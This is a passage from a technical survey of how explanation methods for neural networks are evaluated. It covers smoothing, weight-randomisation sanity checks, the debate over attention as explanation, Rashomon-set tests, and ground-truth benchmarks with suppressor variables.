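### Smoothing

Evaluators can also keep the test unchanged and smooth the explanation, as SmoothGrad does by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz constants of SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME have a finite upper bound, which is proportional to the model's largest gradient and inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. In the max example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the ratio from 300 to about 17.

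Dombrowski and colleagues instead compute the explanation on a copy of the network in which softplus replaces ReLU, with β around 1. They prove that, for a network with a single layer, this is equivalent to averaging over a particular kind of noise. In deeper networks, the resulting maps look similar to SmoothGrad's, but softplus needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. Both methods recovered the original heat map from manipulated images, and both were much harder to attack than the unsmoothed methods, even for an attacker who knew about the smoothing. However, SmoothGrad still failed the constant-shift test whenever the method it averaged did.

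Agarwal and colleagues compared explanation methods on small networks and logistic regression, using three datasets about credit, bail and income. SmoothGrad was the most stable method, by 12.7% on average, but this stability may come at the expense of faithfulness. With softplus and β = 1, the gradient in the max example is about (1.5, 1.5) at both points. This gradient is very stable, but it belongs to a different function and wrongly implies that a tiny increase in x₂ at (1.00, 0.99) would raise the output.

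The smoothed scores are better for larger changes. Suppose an evaluator raises or lowers one feature at a time from (1.00, 0.99) and calculates infidelity over the four possible changes.

| Size of change | Infidelity of the exact gradient (3, 0) | Infidelity of the smoothed gradient (1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.00006 |
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.018 |

A change of 0.1 can make the other feature the larger one, and the smoothed gradient averages over both cases. Yeh and colleagues measured the effect in trained networks by making large changes to the input, such as removing squares from a photograph.

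| Explanation | Max-sensitivity, before and after SmoothGrad | Infidelity, before and after SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| Integrated gradients, MNIST | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| Gradient, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| Gradient, ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNet | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

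For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the scores include multiplication by the input. Smoothing never increased infidelity here. It about halved it on handwritten digits, but the gains on photographs were mostly small. An explanation that Yeh and colleagues optimised for the same removals reached an infidelity of 2.27 on CIFAR-10, far below that of any smoothed explanation.

Kiourti and colleagues report a less favourable result for SmoothGrad, which was the second most robust method in their tests but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity much as Ancona and colleagues did, by correlating summed scores with drops in output. They ask whether robustness trades off against fidelity, but their comparison cannot settle this because the methods differ in more than smoothing. Integrated gradients and input times gradient, which had high fidelity, multiply gradients by the input and so estimate the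 effect of removing parts of the input, while basic SmoothGrad does not. Yeh and colleagues isolated the effect of smoothing by comparing each method with a smoothed version of itself.

Their result applies to modest amounts of noise. The benefit eventually ends because an explanation averaged over ever larger regions approaches a constant explanation, which is perfectly stable but useless. The right amount of smoothing depends on the size of the changes the user cares about. A loan applicant who could raise their income by 10% needs a different amount from an engineer who wants to know what the network does at one exact input.

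## Whether explanations follow changes in the model

Stability tests change the input to a fixed network, but an evaluator can also change the network and keep the input fixed. Under the parameter-sensitivity assumption, a faithful explanation should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Under the model assumption, the explanation should stay the same when another network that makes the same predictions replaces the original. Both expectations can fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

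### Randomising the weights layer by layer

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks on digits and pictures of clothing. In the cascading version of their test, they re-initialised Inception v3 in 17 steps, starting at the output and adding a further block of layers each time. In the independent version, they re-initialised one layer at a time and left the rest as trained, to show which layers the explanation depends on. They compared each new map with the original by rank correlation and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and equals 1 for identical images.

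The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed at any stage. This was partly due to a bug, confirmed by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) in *When Explanations Lie*, that had kept both methods' maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The bug does not explain the failure for later layers. When Sixt et al. randomised VGG-16's last layer, which determines the class scores, the Guided Backpropagation map stayed the same.

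For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depends on whether the evaluator keeps the signs of the scores. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high. The correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Both methods multiply by the input, so if the baseline is black, a black pixel scores zero in any network. This score is correct, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that the multiplication carries the input's structure into the map whatever the weights are. A test that discards the signs therefore penalises these methods for a similarity that any faithful method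 with the same baseline would show, even on a linear model.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they fitted over 95% of the training examples. Such a network has memorised its data and learned nothing general about digits. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed, while Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

### Why positive-only rules lose the later layers

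Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in a large family of methods that pass relevance backwards by special rules. The basic rule of relevance propagation gives neuron i in the lower layer a share of neuron k's relevance in proportion to aᵢwᵢₖ, which can be negative. A popular variant, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions:

share of i = max(0, aᵢwᵢₖ) / Σₕ max(0, aₕwₕₖ).

The shares for one layer form a matrix Z with no negative entries. Passing a relevance vector v from the output down through L layers gives Z₁Z₂⋯Z_L v. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying this matrix by v gives (γ·v)c, a multiple of c, so v affects only the size and sign of the result. Software rescales the map before displaying it, which removes differences in size.

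A network with two neurons in each layer can show the effect. Suppose that in every layer, the first neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, while the second neuron passes 0.4 to the first neuron below and 0.6 to the second. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

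| Layers passed | Explanation of "cat" | Explanation of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer replaces the two explanations with positive mixtures of the same vectors, which brings them closer together. Negative shares can prevent this. If the neurons pass on (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the gap between the explanations doubles with each layer, and after five layers they are (16.5, −15.5) and (−15.5, 16.5).

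To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues placed two random relevance vectors at a late layer, passed both down to earlier layers, and computed the cosine similarity of the results. They used 200 images for each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the modified rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99. On the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999, so the effect doesn't require great depth. On VGG-16, this rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph.

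The basic relevance rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets them influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is strong evidence for their account. Rules that give some weight to negative contributions usually converged as well, and those with enough negative weight to avoid convergence produced noisy maps. Another common compromise uses the basic rule in the final dense layers and the modified rules in the convolutional ones. With this compromise on VGG-16, the later layers could make whole regions brighter or darker but could not pick out different details.

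The rule and the depth of the network cause this, not non-linearity. A deep network without ReLU units computes a linear function, but the z⁺ shares would still be non-negative and their product would still approach rank one.

| Method | Effect of randomising the later layers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Map changes | Both use the gradient of the class score |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Multiplication by the input |
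| Relevance propagation, z⁺ rule | Map hardly changes, though its sign may flip | Product of non-negative matrices |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Negative values set to zero on the way back |
| DeepLIFT | Map changes | Positive and negative relevance mix |

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because standard image datasets usually show one object per picture, so a map that marks the object looks right for any class. They add that the defect may do little harm in tasks where low-level features are enough, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans that contain no conflicting evidence.

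### What survives randomisation

The randomisation test seems to favour the gradient, but removal tests can favour the methods that fail it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks. The removal test replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and measured the fall in the class probability. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients on this test, but did worse under cascading randomisation. Five of the paper's six authors had helped to introduce relevance propagation.

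They trace part of the conflict to the similarity measure. For patches A and B of two maps, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If both patches are independent noise, the expected covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A program that printed random numbers and never looked at the network would therefore appear highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, as Balduzzi and colleagues found for untrained networks, so part of their success in the test may come from noise.

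Cascading randomisation also leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If these layers discard colour, no later layer can respond to it, whether its weights are learned or random. A faithful explanation must then give colour a score of zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two explanations similar.

Large activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron with random, zero-mean weights that receives a group of large activations and a group of small ones. Suppose the large ones are at least K times the small ones. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes more is at most

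1/2 − (1/π) arctan(K/γ),

where γ is the square root of the number of small activations divided by the number of large ones. With K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. With 100 times as many small activations as large ones, it rises to 25%. A region that strongly activates the last intact layer will therefore probably still matter after the layers above it become random. The result covers a single neuron, but the relevance maps that Binder and colleagues computed for VGG-16 show the same pattern. Facial features and the outline of a fish stood out before and after randomisation, while grass and the surface of a lake did not.

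Skip connections preserve even more, because they split the computation roughly into A(x; θ) + B(x), where only A depends on the randomised weights θ. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Most of the relevance came through the skip connection, and that part of the map barely changed. The similar explanation was correct in this case because the network's behaviour had not changed much.

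These arguments undermine the use of SSIM scores to rank methods, but they don't vindicate Guided Backpropagation or the z⁺ rule. These methods' maps can stay almost identical when the explained class changes, and activations that survive randomisation can't justify that. The removal test that favoured them is also weak evidence. Blurring patches may produce images outside the training distribution, and on photographs of one object a method could do well by marking the object regardless of the class. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights enough to change the predictions should change the explanation. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether randomisation has any effect.

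The data can also affect the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked the object each trained network relied on, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so both methods passed. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text.

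### Repairing the randomisation test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two repairs. Smooth MPRT, named after the model parameter randomisation test, averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing it. It also randomises from the input upwards, so that the later layers no longer receive the learned features. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and avoids comparing maps. It computes

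(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the original explanation, ê is the explanation of the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. Entropy is high when the scores spread evenly over many bins. The idea is that explanations of a random network should be less orderly.

Averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look less sensitive to the weights and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest SSIM gap between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If the averaging removed most of the noise, noise accounts for little of the gap.

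Efficient MPRT changed the rankings much more and placed Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods. It also usually ranked random attributions lower than the original test did, though in some settings relevance propagation, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad still ranked below random attributions. One weakness is that the formula uses a histogram, which does not record where the scores are. If a map moved from the dog to the cat with the same set of values, the test would show no change.

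Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of each test from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give steady results after a minor disturbance of the input or the weights, and different results after a disruptive one. Over 16 combinations of data, network and explanation methods, the averages were 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original MPRT. The original never scored highest, but the other two improved on it only modestly. Explanations from every method changed to some extent under randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass the simple yes-or-no test.

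That verdict depends on how much change is required to pass. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, propose a formal threshold for the layer-by-layer version. They define sensitivity as 1 − SSIM, average it over layers and images, and pass a method if the result is at least 0.01. The threshold comes from a scale on which people rate two images with an SSIM of 0.99 as almost indistinguishable. It is lenient, because a method insensitive to 16 of 17 layers would still pass if its SSIM fell to 0.8 for the remaining one, giving an average sensitivity of 0.012.

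Researchers still use the original test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to an image model designed to be interpretable. It takes the low similarity as a sign that the marked regions are the ones the model uses, although random noise would also have produced low similarity.

### Models that agree on every real input

The opposite expectation is that models with the same predictions should get the same explanation. As the comparison with linear models showed, this can fail without any non-linearity when the data are correlated. If a lender's records contain each applicant's income twice, as x₁ and x₂, the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ give the same prediction for every real applicant, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both attributions are correct, because the models would respond differently if someone changed only one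 copy. An evaluator who relied on the model assumption would nevertheless call the attribution method unfaithful.

Non-linear models can disagree in this way even with a single feature, whereas two linear models of one feature must be identical if they agree at two different values. Let x be the number of rooms in a house, and compare f(x) = x with g(x) = x − sin(2πx)/π. They give the same output for every whole number, and so for every real house, but at these values the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the feature the same score in both models here, because completeness fixes the score when there is only one feature.

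Two networks can also compute the same function by different steps. For inputs that are never negative, such as pixel brightness, these two networks both output x₁:

| Network | Gradient at (1, 1) | z⁺ relevance at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the lower network, the z⁺ rule assigns all the relevance to the unit with the positive contribution, then divides it equally between the inputs. Which method is wrong depends on what "reasoning" means. If it means how the output depends on the inputs, the gradient is right and the z⁺ rule is wrong, since changing x₂ has no effect on either network's output. If it means the steps of the computation, the gradient misses a difference between the networks, because one adds x₂ and then subtracts it again, but the z⁺ scores don't describe those steps accurately either.

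Adding the same amount to every raw class score, or logit, also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the input. For example, a classifier with logits (2x₁, 0) gives the same probabilities as one with logits (2x₁ + 5x₂, 5x₂). The gradient of the first class's logit is (2, 0) in the first classifier and (2, 5) in the second. An attribution would rank x₂ as the most important feature for the second classifier's logit, although x₂ has no influence on its probabilities. Explaining logits avoids the misleading negative scores that Cai and colleagues described, but it introduces this ambiguity. An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by explaining the difference between the two logits, which is 2x₁ for both classifiers.

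People can also alter a model so that its attributions are misleading, as studies cited by Sixt and colleagues demonstrate.

### The dispute over attention

The best-known argument about models that agree on their outputs concerns attention in recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied the BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads in both directions. It produces a hidden state hₜ at each word, which can also carry information about the surrounding words. Attention assigns the positions weights αₜ, which sum to 1, and the classifier receives only the weighted average Σₜ αₜhₜ. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

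"Attention is not Explanation" begins by comparing how attention and gradients rank the words in a text. It measures their agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when the rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. For contrast, it also uses a simpler network that encodes each word separately.

| Data | BiLSTM | Each word encoded separately |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
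| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Hospital records, type of anaemia | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Short stories requiring two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 |

For the BiLSTM, the agreement with leave-one-out scores was similarly weak. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither measure is the correct answer and that many irrelevant words could lower τ. But such noise should also have lowered the agreement in the simpler network and the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out, and both were generally much higher.

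"Attention is not Explanation" kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often barely affected the output, even when one word had carried most of the weight. An optimiser then searched for the most different weights that moved the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The weights it found were often almost as different from the originals as they could be. In one negative film review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. The main exception was for patients whom the network classified as diabetic. A few words probably decided those cases, so moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

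The likely reason is redundancy, as with the duplicated income column. If every hidden state contained the same vector h, then Σₜ αₜh = h for any attention weights αₜ that sum to 1. Real hidden states differ, but a BiLSTM can spread the same evidence over many positions, so a weight on the position of "waste" is not necessarily a weight on that word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced the alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so the optimiser could adjust 179 weights to keep a single output constant. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one of several explanations, so finding another does not refute it.

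"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests, the simplest of which makes the attention uniform. On two news datasets this lowered F1, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect classifier, by less than 0.01. The paper dropped those datasets because the models did not need attention. The second test compared eight models that differed only in their random starting weights. Their attention was fairly consistent on short film-review sentences but varied greatly for patients without diabetes. Similar models can therefore have different explanations even when nobody has searched for them.

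For the third test, they trained complete alternative models to match the original's predictions while moving the attention away from the original's. The loss for each text was

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where a is the alternative model and b the original, TVD is the distance between their predictions, KL is a measure of how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets the balance. Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context, to find out whether the weights mark useful words.

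| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BiLSTM | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM with uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Alternative BiLSTM | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Word model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word model, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
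| Word model, original BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word model, an alternative BiLSTM's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The alternative models in the third row were as accurate as the originals, but their attention differed from the originals' by 0.405 to 0.514, on a scale with a maximum of 0.693. So Jain and Wallace were right that very different attention can accompany nearly the same predictions, although the effect was smaller than their method suggested. For the last row, Wiegreffe and Pinter used alternatives whose attention was mostly further from the original's. On both film datasets, the original BiLSTM's weights were the best guides, and the weights from these alternatives were worse than uniform weights.

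Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training puts something meaningful into the attention weights. The evidence supports this, but attention weights can be useful to another model without being faithful to the original, for the same reason that retraining tests can mislead. The alternative models classified film reviews about as well as the originals, although the poor guidance from their attention showed that it did not point to useful words. A model's accuracy therefore gives no assurance that its attention points to useful words. The alternative models also do not prove that the original's attention is unfaithful. They have different weights and may combine the words differently, in which case each model's attention could be faithful to that model.

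Later work found limits to the effect. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), alternative attention was harder to find for a recurrent model trained with an additional language-modelling task, except for an outlier on the diabetes data. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method did not produce different attention for question answering or for inference between sentences. However, failing to find an alternative is weak evidence that none exists. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate was mostly about BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, unlike transformers, which have many.

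### Testing sets of equally accurate models

Evaluators can train many models and keep the good ones instead of constructing an alternative model. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models from six families for each of two tasks, predicting house prices and predicting wine quality. They kept every model whose error was within 15% of the lowest, a collection called a Rashomon set. They then applied metamorphic tests, which check whether results change consistently when the input changes and don't require knowing the correct attribution.

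One test compares pairs of models whose attributions rank different features highest. If the attributions reflect a real difference, changing each model's top feature should affect that model's predictions more than the other's. Another test compares pairs with the same top feature. Their predictions should move in the same direction when that feature changes.

| Result | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
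|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |
| Of these, pairs that fail the test | 76% | 72% | 66% | – |
| Pairs with the same top feature whose predictions move in different directions | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |

If an independent coin toss decided each model's response, the test for different top features would fail 75% of the time. Spieker and colleagues infer that disagreements between explanations often come from the explanation method, not from the models. Another possible cause is that SHAP measures a contribution relative to average inputs, while the test measures the response to a fixed shift. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect the two measurements to match. LIME's near-total agreement could mean either that one feature dominates in all the models or that LIME smooths over their differences.

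The experiment does not fully test the model assumption, since two models can have similar average errors and still disagree on many individual houses. It also provides little evidence about neural networks. Spieker and colleagues included them among the 85 candidates, but none was accurate enough for either set. All 16 models in the house-price set were boosted trees, and the 27 in the wine set were boosted trees and forests. Tree models change their output in steps, so a small shift in a feature may have no effect, which could account for some of the failures.

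## Whether tests with planted answers reveal what a network uses

Some tests score an attribution by how closely it matches one that evaluators treat as correct. Tests that randomise weights or compare equivalent models need no such reference. To get the reference, evaluators ask people to mark the evidence for each answer, or they build a dataset so that they know which features carry information about the label. Both methods assume that the network relies on the evidence in the reference. If it solves the task in another way, a faithful attribution will score poorly.

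### Human annotations as the answer key

Some datasets already include answers that evaluators can check attributions against. For example, SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, includes ratings of individual words from very negative to very positive, and evaluators often compare attributions with these ratings. Other evaluators rely on single examples. Ju and colleagues describe researchers who preferred their own method because only that method marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative in the phrase "used to be my favorite".

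They tested whether a network needs the same evidence as people do. They trained a BERT model to 65.7% accuracy on RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset in which each item has a passage, a question and four possible answers. They then replaced every question with an empty string, without retraining. The model kept its original answer on 64.0% of items (68.4% of those it had answered correctly and 55.4% of those it had got wrong). In most of the unchanged cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. These figures imply an accuracy of at least 45% without questions, compared with 25% for guessing.

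A faithful attribution might therefore give the question little credit on many items, and an annotator would mark that as a mistake. But the experiment doesn't establish the correct attribution. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the question when it was present, because the question and the passage may be redundant, like "superb" and "brilliant" in the earlier example. An empty question is also unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

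Ju and colleagues accept that agreement with annotators has some value. Many attribution methods do not use the annotations, so any resemblance to them may come from the network, but it may also come from the input alone, as it did for the edge detector of Adebayo and colleagues. Scoring attributions against object outlines in photographs has the same risks.

### Features that cancel noise

Designers of artificial data know exactly which features relate to the label, but using the other features can improve a network's predictions. Suppose a model has to estimate a truck's load, s, from the truck's total weight, x₁ = s + d, and its empty weight, x₂ = d. If heavy trucks are no more likely than light ones to carry large loads, x₂ alone is of no use for predicting the load. Yet the perfect model is f(x) = x₁ − x₂, which gives both features coefficients of the same size.

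Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. If s and d vary equally, the best linear estimate from x₁ alone explains only half the variation in the load, while adding x₂ explains all of it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes suppression in causal terms. The total weight depends on both the load and the truck, so among trucks with the same total weight, one that is heavier when empty must carry a lighter load. The empty weight is therefore informative about the load only when the total weight is also given. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that parts of a photograph's background that reflect the lighting could also be suppressors.

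Wilming et al. (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables*, propose that a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the label. A suppressor improves a model's predictions but has no such association, so by their definition a high score for one is a false positive. They built a linear dataset with suppressors and tested methods including relevance propagation, LIME and SHAP. Most of the methods failed to distinguish the important features from the suppressors.

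### Explaining the data or the model

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, analyse the same kind of example and distinguish the filter from the pattern. The filter is the weight vector, which specifies how to extract the answer. The pattern specifies where the answer shows up in the data. For a linear model with output y, the pattern is

a = cov[x, y] / var(y).

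In the truck example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). The filter's direction depends largely on the noise, because the weights have to cancel it. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from the weights alone which part of the input carries the signal.

PatternNet passes patterns backwards through a network in place of weights. A companion method, PatternAttribution, multiplies each weight by the matching pattern. For a total weight of 13 tonnes and an empty weight of 8, the model outputs 5.

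| Explanation | Score for total weight | Score for empty weight | Predicted output without the empty weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 13 | −8 | 13 |
| PatternAttribution | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Both sets of scores add up to the output. But if an evaluator sets the empty weight to zero, the output rises to 13. Input times gradient predicts this rise exactly, while PatternAttribution predicts none of it.

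The score of −8 is therefore a false positive if the explanation should describe which measurements indicate a heavy load, but correct if it should describe the model. An engineer who wants to know what happens when someone mistypes the empty weight needs an explanation of the model. Faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, also concerns the model. If heavy trucks began to carry heavier loads, the pattern for x₂ would become positive even though the model would still subtract x₂.

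Kindermans and colleagues also tested their approach on VGG-16 by measuring how much information about each neuron's output remained after they subtracted the estimated signal from its input. In the higher layers, the weight direction removed little more of this information than a random direction, while the learned patterns removed much more. This is good evidence that weights and patterns differ in trained networks as well as in toy examples. PatternAttribution also did best in a removal test that replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their average colour. This result seems to conflict with the truck example, but a patch can contain both signal and suppressor pixels, so the test may not separate them.

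### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the approach to non-linear tasks. Its images contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, on a noisy background, and the network has to assign each image to one of two classes.

| Task | What determines the class |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T-shape near the top left or an L-shape near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but they scale the background instead of being added to it |
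| XOR | Both shapes are present, with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other |
| Rigid | A T or an L, moved and rotated at random |

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes each background pixel resemble its neighbours, which turns the pixels around a shape into suppressors. A network can use them to estimate the noise on top of the shape and subtract that estimate.

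Clark and colleagues used 16 methods to explain a linear classifier, a dense network and a convolutional network. They compared the methods with four baselines that ignore the network, including random scores and the edge detectors Sobel and Laplace. Popular methods often did not perform significantly better than the random scores or the edge detectors. PatternNet, which suits the linear case, was weaker on most of the non-linear tasks. Explanations also differed greatly between architectures trained on the same task. Clark and colleagues warn that this could lead to misinterpretation, but the explanations should differ if the networks use different pixels.

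The edge detectors succeed partly because the benchmark uses tetrominoes, which have sharp outlines. The answer key for the rigid task is also debatable, because it counts attribution to pixels just outside the shape as an error. A network may need those pixels to distinguish a T from an L, since the two shapes differ in which squares are empty as well as in which are filled.

XOR tasks raise a problem for the definition of importance. Neither shape's sign is associated with the class on its own, so if every important feature must be, the task has no important features. The definition has to allow for features that are informative in combination, but a suppressor is also informative in combination with other features.

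### A method for reducing false positives

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt the pattern idea to individual predictions. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model w around the input, as LIME does. It then takes real examples near the input and calculates how each feature varies with the linear model's output ỹ = w·x:

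a = cov[x, ỹ] / (var(ỹ) + λ),

where nearby examples count more and λ stabilises the result.

In one example, the features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier uses (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), whose gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor x₃ gets the largest score. PatternLocal's scores are proportional to (−1, 1, 0), so x₃ gets a score of zero.

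However, the proof uses covariances from the whole dataset, and these change when nearby examples are given more weight. If s₁, s₂ and d all have a variance of 1 and the weighting is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores become proportional to (−1, 1, 1). With a very narrow weighting, they return to the gradient. PatternLocal therefore removes the suppressor only if the neighbourhood is wide, which makes the explanation less local. In the simulation by Gjølbye and colleagues, the average score of x₃ was close to zero.

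On XAI-TRIS images with a dense network, PatternLocal was clearly the best method for the XOR and rigid tasks, except on the rigid task with smoothed noise, where it beat the other attribution methods but was no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse. When Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise in the XOR task, every method except PatternLocal got worse.

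They also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the network had to tell regular lesions from irregular ones. They used two measures, and lower is better for both. Earth mover's distance measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, and importance mass error is the share of attribution outside them.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside, all scores | Distance, top scores only | Share outside, top scores only |
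|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

PatternLocal ranked near last when all scores counted. When only scores above 0.9 counted, it had the lowest distance, but integrated gradients still placed a smaller share outside the lesions on average, though this varied greatly between scans. These results do not support the paper's statement that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned its settings to match the correct answers on separate validation images, which a user without correct answers could not do.

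Even a perfect result would show only that PatternLocal finds features associated with the class, not that it is faithful, because the best network for the XOR example uses x₃.

### A watermark that the network may or may not use

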